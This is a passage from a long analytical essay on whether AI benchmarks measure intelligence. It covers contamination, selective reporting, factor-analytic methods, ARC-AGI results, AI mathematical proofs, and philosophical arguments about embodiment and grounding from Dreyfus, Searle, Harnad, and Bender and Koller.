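A test without any of these faults can still cover too little of its subject. Medical licensing questions cover a small part of what doctors do, and 12 Python projects cover a small part of software engineering. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. One benchmark, BBQ, asks questions designed to expose social bias. Its ranking of models by accuracy was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. A model can apparently do well on BBQ by reasoning well. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a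 model.

#### Selective reporting

Comparisons between models depend on which results developers publish as well as how they obtained them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis (Kearns, 2025), cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that selective reporting of commercial models' results had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers.

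The effect can occur even when every individual result is honest. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of the ten will score about 3 points above its true level. If the company publishes only that score, it will appear to lead a rival that tested a single, equally good version. Statistical tests that accounted for the number of attempts would expose this, but most of the papers in the review by Bean and colleagues used no statistical tests.

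### Separating ability from size and error

Kearns's own proposal is a statistical method for working out which abilities lie behind a set of scores. The starting point is factor analysis, the technique psychologists use to infer a few underlying traits from many test results. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" adds the size of each AI model, meaning its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. In simplified form it has two equations:

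score on a subtask = (weights × abilities) + error

ability = (weight × logarithm of size) + remainder

Suppose two models have the same number of parameters. If one is better at every subtask that involves humour or sarcasm, the method attributes the difference to ability. If it is better at only one, perhaps because it handles an unusual answer format well, the method assigns the difference to the error term. The size term captures any advantage that larger models have in general. Before fitting the equations, Kearns transforms the scores to account for lucky guesses and for the S-shaped curve along which scores rise with ability.

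Kearns applied the method to 4,395 openly available models and 19 subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice problems in logic, language and common sense. Ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which rose with model size and accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the subtasks shared. The structured model produced three main factors, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. They correspond loosely to simple counting and parsing, common-sense judgement, and keeping track of several steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor in earlier studies was best explained as a stand-in for model size.

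The results do not fully support this conclusion. A version with the transformed scores but no size term produced almost the same split, with 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the transformation, rather than the size term, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Kearns also removed the effect of size from each subtask's scores and found that the average rank correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Some of the remaining correlation could still reflect scale, since parameter count ignores how much data a model was trained on. But these numbers fit a general factor that is partly size about as well as one that is entirely size.

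Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a subtask left out of the analysis. The structured model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. It beat the principal-components method on 12 of 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The method is a sensible way to look for abilities behind the scores, but it has not yet been shown to find them better than the alternatives, and its data come from a single multiple-choice benchmark.

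### A network of predicted correlations

Statistics alone cannot decide whether a factor should be called "reasoning". Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that deciding this requires a theory stated in advance. A nomological network, an idea from Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 paper, describes how a construct should relate to other constructs and to observable things. On this account, the claim that a model can reason is a prediction that its scores will fit a particular pattern.

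Researchers would map how abilities relate to one another before writing any test questions. Freiesleben suggests borrowing the map from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, in which reasoning covers narrower tasks such as continuing a sequence, solving syllogisms and planning. The map should also state, for example, that reasoning correlates with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. Researchers would then build a benchmark for each narrow task and check that it agrees with independent benchmarks of the same task. Finally, they would combine the task scores into a reasoning score and check whether its correlations with other abilities match the map.

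If models with high reasoning scores turn out to have poor working memory, either the tests are bad or the theory linking the two abilities is wrong about AI, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. Freiesleben would suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature. Researchers may need to revise the theory for language models, but Freiesleben thinks they should start from human psychology, because people will understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever researchers intend.

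This standard is demanding, and Freiesleben offers no data on whether any benchmark meets it. The study by Desai and colleagues comes closest to a check, although it grouped benchmarks by what the benchmarks' creators said they measured, not by a psychological theory. If the labels are right, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Often, though, rankings agreed about as well across capability labels as within them. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. In some cases, sharing a format such as multiple choice mattered more to agreement than sharing a subject.

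Scores on different capability tests may be correlated because the tests do not measure the separate skills they are named for, or because those skills really do rise together in AI models, as the common-factor argument would predict. The choice of models may also contribute, since the open models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and differences in size raise all the correlations. Under each explanation, a high score on a reasoning test is much stronger evidence that a model is good at tests in general than that it has a distinct ability to reason.

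### When a flawed test still ranks systems correctly

Defenders of benchmarks have a good reply to much of this. Most people use scores to compare systems, and an error that affects every system equally doesn't change which one scores higher. For example, the ranking of models stayed the same when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set.

Consider an invented benchmark of 100 tasks, of which 16 are faulty and reject correct answers.

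| System | Sound tasks solved (of 84) | Faulty tasks passed (of 16) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| C | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| D | 77 | 6 | 83 |

The reply works for A and B because the faulty tasks lower both scores but B, the better system, still scores higher. It fails for C and D. C solves more of the sound tasks, but D has seen some of the original fixes in training and passes six tasks that it should have failed. The test has the same flaws in both comparisons, but C and D are close together near the top of the scale, and only D can exploit the flaws. When developers announce a new record, the gap between the high scores is often similarly small.

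Contamination is particularly unlikely to cancel out, because it depends on what each developer put into its training data. A company that filters carefully will look worse than an equally good rival that does not. Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. The longer a benchmark has been public, the more copies and discussions of it new models can learn from. Some of the rise in scores from one year to the next may therefore come from exposure. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect this has happened with reasoning benchmarks, though they have not measured how much of the rise it explains.

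Kearns points out that separate measurements of the same ability should average out the faults of any one test. Averaging dilutes the effect of a wrong answer key in one mathematics benchmark, since the other benchmarks are unaffected, but it does not reduce faults that the benchmarks share. If a developer's training data include copies of twenty public tests, its model will score higher on all twenty, and the average will be as inflated as the individual scores.

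The reply also applies only to comparisons between AI systems. A firm deciding how many of its bug reports to give a model needs the score itself to be accurate, and so does anyone comparing the model with people. Human test-takers have usually not seen the test and its solutions beforehand, so when a contaminated model beats the human baseline, contamination has inflated only the model's score.

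## The objection that correct answers do not show intelligence

Some critics would still object to benchmarks even if the answer keys were right, the tasks covered their subject, and no developer had trained a model on them. Two systems can give the same answers for very different reasons, so an examiner who sees only the answers cannot tell whether intelligence produced them.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, makes this case against Chen and colleagues. It is the longer version of a reply the three published in *Nature* in March 2026. Quattrociocchi is a computer scientist, Capraro studies human behaviour, and Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of claims about language models.

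### From behaviour to mechanism

Quattrociocchi and colleagues begin by arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including ones nobody had prepared the system for. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. They say later writers weakened the term until broad success on benchmarks was enough.

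They then argue that benchmark success cannot meet the older standard, because a benchmark isolates a narrow skill from its context and a system can often score well by matching patterns. Their example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed the Turing test by exploiting conversational cues and inexpert judges' gullibility. They also cite economic studies that found that AI had modest effects.

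The objection depends mainly on the distinction between behaviour and the processes that produce it. Behaviourist psychologists studied what people and animals did without referring to mental states, but cognitive psychologists later stressed that quite different processes can produce similar behaviour. In 1964, Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the birds went on to sort pictures they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this does not imply abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond the trained task. The same may be true of LLMs. Their answers resemble human answers, but on this view the resemblance does not show whether the underlying processes include judgement, error correction or reliable generalisation.

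The pigeon experiment supports the argument less well than it seems to. Sorting new photographs is a kind of generalisation, and Herrnstein and Loveland credited the birds with a concept in the title of their paper, "Complex visual concept in the pigeon". A researcher who doubted this would test the birds on drawings, silhouettes or people seen from behind, and would get the answer from their behaviour. The experiment shows that one kind of test is too few, but it gives no reason to reject behaviour as evidence.

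### How people and models judge news sources

The critics' direct evidence about LLMs comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which Quattrociocchi co-authored. The researchers had six LLMs and a group of people evaluate news outlets using the same structured procedure, and compared the results with experts' ratings. The models often matched the experts, but the researchers think the models may have relied on word associations and statistical regularities rather than reasoning about the context as a person would. They call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces checking.

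Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that when the evidence about a controversial outlet was mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, citing missing corroboration or the consequences of a mistake. The models tended to classify the same outlets confidently, even when the material they read mentioned the uncertainty.

An earlier paper from the same project, *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of what relying on word associations might look like. Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 each read text from the home pages of 2,302 news sites, labelled each site reliable or unreliable, and listed the words on the page that had determined the label. The researchers compared the labels with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites.

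The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the sites it rated unreliable. They did worse on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected a third of them. All three models rejected reliable right-leaning sites substantially more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. The words they most often listed as decisive for unreliable sites included "trump", "biden" and "deep state", while two of the models often listed "local news" for reliable sites.

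A second rating service, Media Bias Fact Check, sorts outlets into high, medium and low credibility. The models gave the expected label to more than 90 per cent of the outlets in the high and low groups. They differed on the medium group, which is harder to classify. GPT-4o mini called 75 per cent of those outlets unreliable, Llama 66 per cent and Gemini about half.

A system that judged sites by their vocabulary would usually agree with the experts, because many unreliable sites write about the deep state. But it would misjudge a careful conservative newspaper, and these models made roughly that mistake. The pattern of errors is therefore better evidence of how the models reach their answers than the rate of agreement is.

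It is still not strong evidence. NewsGuard's staff consider things like a site's corrections policy, which the home page may not show. A person who saw only the home page might also go by vocabulary. The later study addressed this problem by giving people and models the same procedure. The words a model lists when asked are also not a record of what produced its answer. The three models in the earlier paper date from 2024, so current systems may behave differently.

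### When a different process matters

Three pupils might each get 20 multiplication problems right in different ways. Ana works them out on paper, Ben uses an abacus, and Cal has memorised the answer sheet. We would still say that Ben can multiply, although his method differs from Ana's. Cal cannot, and the teacher can find this out by setting a problem that isn't on the sheet.

The step from "different process" to "not intelligent" therefore needs another premise. One possible premise is that only processes like the human one count as intelligent, but that would settle the question by definition and rule out any machine, however capable. A better premise is that the process behind an LLM's answers is like Cal's and will fail when the problems change. Researchers can test this premise because it concerns what the system will do in new situations. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mostly argue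 for this second premise, and their best evidence, the overconfidence on uncertain cases, is itself an observation of behaviour.

Critics go too far when they say that similar behaviour provides no insight into the process behind it. Suppose a shallow process would pass a new variation of a task half the time and a general one would pass 95 per cent of the time. If the variations are independent, ten passes in a row are about 600 times as likely from the general process as from the shallow one. But if one shortcut works on all ten, they amount to a single test. The practical question is whether anyone can design tests that shortcuts do not pass.

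### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

The computer scientist François Chollet has tried to do this, starting from a different definition of intelligence. In 2019, Chollet argued that benchmarks measure skill, and that a developer can buy skill with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts. Chollet proposed to define intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form:

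intelligence = skill gained on unfamiliar tasks / (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is what the system brings to the task, and experience is what it takes in while learning the task. Suppose two players reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20,000. They would get equal marks on an exam at the end, but the first would score far higher on Chollet's measure, provided that neither knew more about cards to begin with.

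Under this definition, the imaginary look-up table that has an answer to every question has zero intelligence, however good its answers are, because all its skill is prior knowledge and it learns nothing. The definition also makes no reference to brains, so a machine could meet it by any process. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs Chollet's tests, similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

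The denominator is hard to measure for an LLM because nobody knows how much of its training data bears on a given task. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are designed to keep this quantity small. Their tasks are new, involve no language or factual knowledge, and need only "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object, which people have from early childhood.

### The ARC-AGI tests

In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing a pattern before and after a change. It has to work out the rule, such as filling in every closed shape, and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 model did well on the test at the end of 2024. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks whether this showed that o3 was intelligent or that the test was a limited measure of intelligence, and proposes a broader benchmark. ARC Prize has conceded that a large fraction of the ARC-AGI-1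 tasks revealed little about general intelligence.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format and made the rules harder. The best entry in its annual competition for programs that run on limited hardware scored 24.03 per cent in 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

Similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 can also come from different processes. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain the grids. It scored 13.33 per cent on the public tasks, close to the 12.64 per cent that the third-placed team scored on the private tasks in 2025. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the neural system that had won that year, the combination scored 31.53 per cent,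 better than either alone. The two programs must have been solving partly different tasks, which their separate scores could not reveal.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small computer games. The player receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and must act and watch what changes to work out which cells form an object, what the rules are and how to win (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Chollet (2026) reports that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent.

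That comparison is harsher than it sounds because of the scoring rule, which The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. For each level that a system completes:

score = (person's actions / system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the person takes 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. The person in the formula is the second-best of ten first-time players, which is a fairly demanding standard. The formula counts only actions that change the game, so thinking longer between moves does not lower a system's score.

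The table gives the best scores by early December 2026, from ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal.

| Version | What the solver must do | Best score by a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | The same, with harder rules | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Discover the rules and goal of a game by playing it | 81.2% in the standard set-up, 100% with developers' own memory features |

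By September, the leading models had reached 90 to 95 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was much faster. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol held the record with 7.8 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2 per cent later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

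A wrong answer can mislead about the process behind it as easily as a right one. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI argued that the test had handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself, so GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action. It scored 38.3 per cent with memory features that also preserve its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarise long histories.

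Chollet accepted the features because OpenAI had not developed them for the test and any customer could use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out software that people have built around the benchmark, with good reason. With a scaffold that researchers had written by hand, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game the researchers knew and zero on one they did not, so much of the intelligence in the first result came from the researchers.

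It is not always clear how much of a result to credit to the model and how much to the people who set it up. Zeng and colleagues built a scaffold that has a model write down each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. Claude models using the scaffold scored 99 per cent on the public games, with no change to their weights. Writing and testing a theory is a general method that would help with many problems, but the models used it here because people told them to.

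### What a solved test of this kind shows

Recordings of play reveal more about a model's process than its final score does. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reviews 160 replays by two models that had scored under half a per cent and identifies three common kinds of failure. In one, the model understood the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood the game as a whole.

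GPT-6 Astra instead invented a compact shorthand for each game to record objects, positions, rules and planned moves. With the memory features on, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. A program that tried moves until something worked could not finish in so few actions. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

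The result counts against the claim that these systems only match patterns in familiar material. Astra learned games it had not seen, without instructions and from less interaction than most people needed. This is close to the generalisation under novelty that Quattrociocchi and colleagues call for.

But counting actions captures only part of Chollet's denominator, because it covers experience within a game and leaves out earlier training. The format has been public since March, so a developer could have made thousands of similar games to train a model on. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports some evidence of this from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse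 than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the results are consistent with training on games of the same genre, though the test cannot show how Anthropic trained the model.

People also bring years of experience with games and puzzles, so some practice does not disqualify a system. But near-perfect scores within the genre do not measure how far the skill extends beyond it. Results on private games in an unfamiliar style would be more informative than the last few points on ARC-AGI-3.

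ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. It points out that the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the world. It is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027 and which will test whether systems can create new ideas. A sceptic could complain that the goal moves whenever a system reaches it, which is fair if someone presents each version as the test of intelligence. The designers, however, look for tasks that people can do and current AI cannot. A low score therefore makes AI look further behind in general than it is, and a high score shows that one particular gap has closed, which took less than nine months for ARC-AGI-3.

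### Recombination and the open problems of 2026

Mathematics is a harder case for the critics, because a solution to an open problem cannot be in the training data. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discuss AI proofs of some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Citing the Fields Medalist Terence Tao, they say that these proofs mainly reflect an ability to search quickly through existing techniques and recombine them. They add that some Erdős problems stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep.

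The obscurity of the problems cannot explain AI's later successes in mathematics. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that in any network that stays connected when any one link is cut, one can choose a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that thousands of AI agents, working in parallel for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Generations of mathematicians had failed to settle the last two problems.

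The objection that LLMs only recombine known techniques is harder to assess. Like the complaint that they only interpolate, it also applies to most human work. It becomes a testable claim about AI only if critics say what a new technique would look like, so that mathematicians can check the proofs for one.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working with Alpöge on related equations, accused OpenAI of copying an unusual approach that the pair had spent months developing and using it for the Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI denied having any access to their work, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. The proof is equally correct whether people supplied the main idea and the agents carried it out, as Buckmaster's account implies, or the agents found the idea themselves, as OpenAI's does. The Riemann proof raises a similar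 question, because a mathematician and a model worked on it together. The critics' general point holds up better here than their particular claim about recombination, because a finished proof does not show who or what had the idea.

According to Faisal, the ARC Prize organisers take the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results to show that AI can work exhaustively through an open problem once someone has stated it formally. This reading seems reasonable, because in all three cases people had posed the problem long before. These results give little evidence of whether AI can find the questions and concepts from which a new field grows.

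Success in mathematics does not guarantee success elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol proved a famous conjecture and, in the same month, failed at games that untrained people can solve. Missing memory features explain some of that failure, but the model was still far below the human standard when it had them.

### Problem-solving as a proxy for understanding

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that LLMs can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, but they object to AI companies using such problems as a contest. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding and insight. Reaching that goal takes time and depends on people working together.

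The Fields medallists recognise that AI can improve and speed up research. Vanguardia's *Alertan 25 ganadores de la Medalla Fields del choque entre la IA* reports that they worry about large numbers of mathematical claims, some true and some false, arriving faster than anyone can check them or connect them with earlier work. They also fear that credit will go to the wrong people when companies announce solutions before others can study them.

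This complaint differs from that of Quattrociocchi and colleagues. The medallists are concerned with whether mathematicians will understand the results, and one can share that concern while believing that the models understand them perfectly well. But the declaration also bears on measurement. A person could rarely solve a famous problem without gaining insight that others could learn from, so the number of solved problems was a fair guide to progress in understanding. If AI systems solve problems without producing such insight, that number may rise much faster than mathematicians' understanding.

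Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the objections will seem less convincing over time. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), published by the site Proofs and Prompts, Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has changed before. Mathematicians came to accept proofs that rely on computers. They also accepted the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof took several decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that groups of mathematicians will interpret AI proofs in the same way. The comparison is good up to a point, but people wrote each part of the classification and could answer questions about it. When AI agents produce a proof in 88 hours, there may at first be nobody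 who can do that.

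## The argument that understanding requires a body in the world

Critics who think correct answers can come from the wrong process disagree about what the right process needs. Some philosophers and roboticists think it needs a body. In their view, a system that has only processed text does not know what the text is about, even if it scores well on benchmarks, because it has never lifted, tasted or bumped into anything.

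People who defend this view often run together three theses:

- The constitutive thesis is that understanding consists partly in bodily engagement with the world.
- The developmental thesis is that a learner needs a body to acquire understanding.
- The evidential thesis is that only success in the physical world could convince us that a system understands.

If the constitutive thesis is true, part of knowing what "heavy" means is being ready to brace before lifting a full suitcase. If the developmental thesis is true, a child has to lift things to learn the word, but she could later lose the use of her arms and still understand it. Someone who holds only the evidential thesis can leave open whether either of these is true, but won't credit a machine with knowing what "heavy" means until it has carried heavy objects.

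### Understanding as skilled coping

The best-known defence of the constitutive thesis in debates about AI is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Drawing on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus argued that people do not perceive things by applying explicit rules to explicit facts, as AI programs of the time did. Suppose you reach for a glass of water and get milk by mistake. The first sip tastes of neither. Once you guess that it is milk, you can make out details such as whether it is fresh or sour. You guess milk rather than petrol because you are at a meal and expect certain things. A program would have to start from separate features and build up to the whole.

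Dreyfus located these expectations in the body. To learn to feel silk, a person must learn to move a hand in a certain way and expect certain sensations. A blind man using a cane notices what it touches, rather than its weight or its pressure on his palm.

Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, describes how people acquire skills in five stages. A novice driver changes gear when the speedometer reaches a set number, and an advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver chooses what to pay attention to and feels responsible for the result. A proficient driver sees at once that the car is going too fast for a wet bend but still has to decide whether to brake, while an expert slows down without having to decide. On this account, the expert needs no mental picture of the goal. A good tennis player senses only whether a swing is getting closer to feeling right,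 and the body adjusts accordingly. Dreyfus calls this kind of action skilful coping.

The argument for the constitutive thesis then runs as follows:

1. Understanding something is, at bottom, being able to deal with it skilfully.
2. That skill consists in a body's readiness to respond to situations, and stored descriptions cannot replace it.
3. A system that only processes text has no such readiness.
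4. Therefore it does not understand what its text is about, whatever it answers.

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch went further in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). On their "enactive" view, an organism's own activity brings forth the world it lives in, rather than its mind building an inner copy of a world that is already there. Their main example is colour, which depends on the perceiver's body and history as well as on surfaces and light, so a bee and a person see different colours in the same flower. The philosopher Alva Noë holds a similar view. According to the blog post *Intelligence and the World*, he describes consciousness as something we do, like a dance, and rejects the picture of a mind that takes in input and produces output.

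Some systems without bodies have acquired the skills in question, which casts doubt on Premise 2. Dreyfus illustrated each of his five stages with chess as well as driving, and he cited an estimate that a chess master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position. But a chess program with no body beat the world champion in 1997. The five stages may be a good description of how people become skilled, but they do not show that the skill needs a body.

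Speech recognition is a more awkward case for Dreyfus because he chose it himself. In 1972 he considered it the most striking example of perception that works from the whole to the parts, and he thought further progress unlikely. Computers now transcribe ordinary speech from almost anyone. He had also argued that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play table tennis. Papert (1968) made fun of this argument in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, and robots now play the game.

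Dreyfus was nevertheless right about the limits of explicit rules, which largely caused the failures he had predicted. In speech recognition, researchers overcame those failures without giving their systems a body. They used neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. By 2002 Dreyfus regarded such networks as a good model of how experience shapes skill, because each example adjusts the strength of many connections and the network need not store it as a separate memory.

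A defender can reply that transcribing speech is not understanding it. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Dreyfus made this kind of argument about a program that answered questions about toy blocks. He wrote that a computer with no concept of needing or wanting would be less intelligent than a "calculating idiot", however clever its answers. By that standard, even a perfect score on a text-based test could not show understanding, because the score records only answers and understanding requires something more. But this version of the thesis no longer predicts anything about scores. A publisher could accept it and still use test results to choose a system for translating manuals.

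People with severe paralysis are a problem for the thesis, regardless of what machines can do. Someone who can barely move can still follow a novel or a physics lecture, and doesn't seem to have lost any part of their understanding. For this reason, Chen and colleagues cited Stephen Hawking in their 2026 defence of machine intelligence. Hawking is a good counterexample to a strict constitutive thesis, but not to the developmental thesis, because he could walk, row and handle things until early adulthood.

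### Searle's room and the robot

John Searle's Chinese room often appears alongside these arguments, although it reaches a different conclusion. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for which symbols to send back when certain symbols come in. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside send in what they call a story and some questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers. These answers are as good as a native speaker's, but Searle understands no Chinese, and a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, whatever the program.

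The robot reply proposes putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it can walk about, hammer nails and eat. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's legs, but he does not know this and goes on matching shapes. If the argument works against a program that handles only text, it works against the robot too. Searle thinks understanding requires the causal powers of a brain, which both lack, though some other material might also turn out to have them.

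Searle thought a robot body would only add more symbols, so one cannot use his Chinese room argument to show that a chatbot understands nothing and then recommend giving it a body so that it will understand.

Defenders of the robot reply can say that Searle is wrong to look for understanding in the man who handles the symbols. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links the reply to causal theories of reference, on which a word is about a thing because the right chain of causes connects them. If such a theory is correct, the robot's symbol for "hamburger" could be about hamburgers even though the man doesn't know what it means, much as you can understand what you are reading although no single nerve cell in your brain does.

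Searle had an answer to a similar objection, that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man does not. He said that the man could memorise the rules, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand Chinese. This answer seems weaker against the robot, because memorising the rules would not put the camera, the legs or the hamburgers inside the man's head, and the causal theory depends on the connections to those things.

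The deeper disagreement is about functionalism, the view that anything playing the right causal role is a mental state, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies functionalism as Searle's broader target. A functionalist can accept that a robot with the right connections understands. Someone who shares Searle's view will want to know what the robot's controller is made of and how it works, which no test of the robot's behaviour will show.

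### Where words get their meaning

Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), asks how symbols in a machine could mean anything to the machine itself. He compares the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more unknown symbols. Someone learning Chinese as a second language might manage it, as codebreakers sometimes do with ancient scripts, but only because they already have a language and experience of the world. Harnad calls the missing link between symbols and the things they are about "grounding".

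His proposed solution starts with two kinds of representation that are not symbols. An iconic representation is an internal copy of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes horses cast on the retina, and it lets a learner tell one horse from another. A categorical representation keeps only the features that separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else, and it lets the learner name a horse. A learner who has grounded "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" from a description and recognise the first zebra it meets.

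On Harnad's account, grounding is much easier to achieve than Dreyfus's bodily skill, because only a basic vocabulary needs contact with the senses. Other words get their meaning through descriptions. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn the categorical features from sensory images, with feedback about their names. Developers now do something close to this when they train models on captioned photographs, so pictures may ground some of the words used by a system without a body.

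Harnad's 1990 test of grounding was whether a system could discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. He counted manipulating objects among the human abilities that a theory of the mind must explain, but left it out of this test. He later required a robot with the full range of human sensory and motor abilities. His blog, *Doing and Feeling*, describes a conversation about a diagram of two triangles in which Anthropic's Claude needed verbal guidance because it grasped the picture poorly. Harnad comments that such models process images in a very rudimentary way and that the model is "of course" blind. Calling the model blind altogether requires his later, stricter standard. By the 1990 standard, its trouble with the triangles is a sign of weak grounding for shapes, which better training could improve.

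Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the grounding problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate with them, which is usually about something outside language. They conclude that a system that learns only from words cannot learn meaning, because it has no access to what speakers intend.

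"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates the argument with a very intelligent octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable and becomes good at predicting what each will say, although it has never seen the things they talk about. One day it cuts the cable and begins answering one islander in the other's place. Its small talk is convincing. Then the islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot give a useful answer because it does not know what a bear or a stick is.

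A text-trained system that gave good advice in such an emergency would count against the argument, or at least against the story. Current language models can do this easily. One reason is that they have better data than the octopus, which overheard only two people chatting. Language models learn from a vast body of writing by people who have met bears, cut sticks and built things, and language carries a great deal of information that people gathered through their bodies. Bender and Koller could answer that the model still matches forms to forms and that its advice has meaning only for the islander. This position is consistent, but the octopus story no longer gives it much support, because the story was persuasive only as long as the octopus failed.

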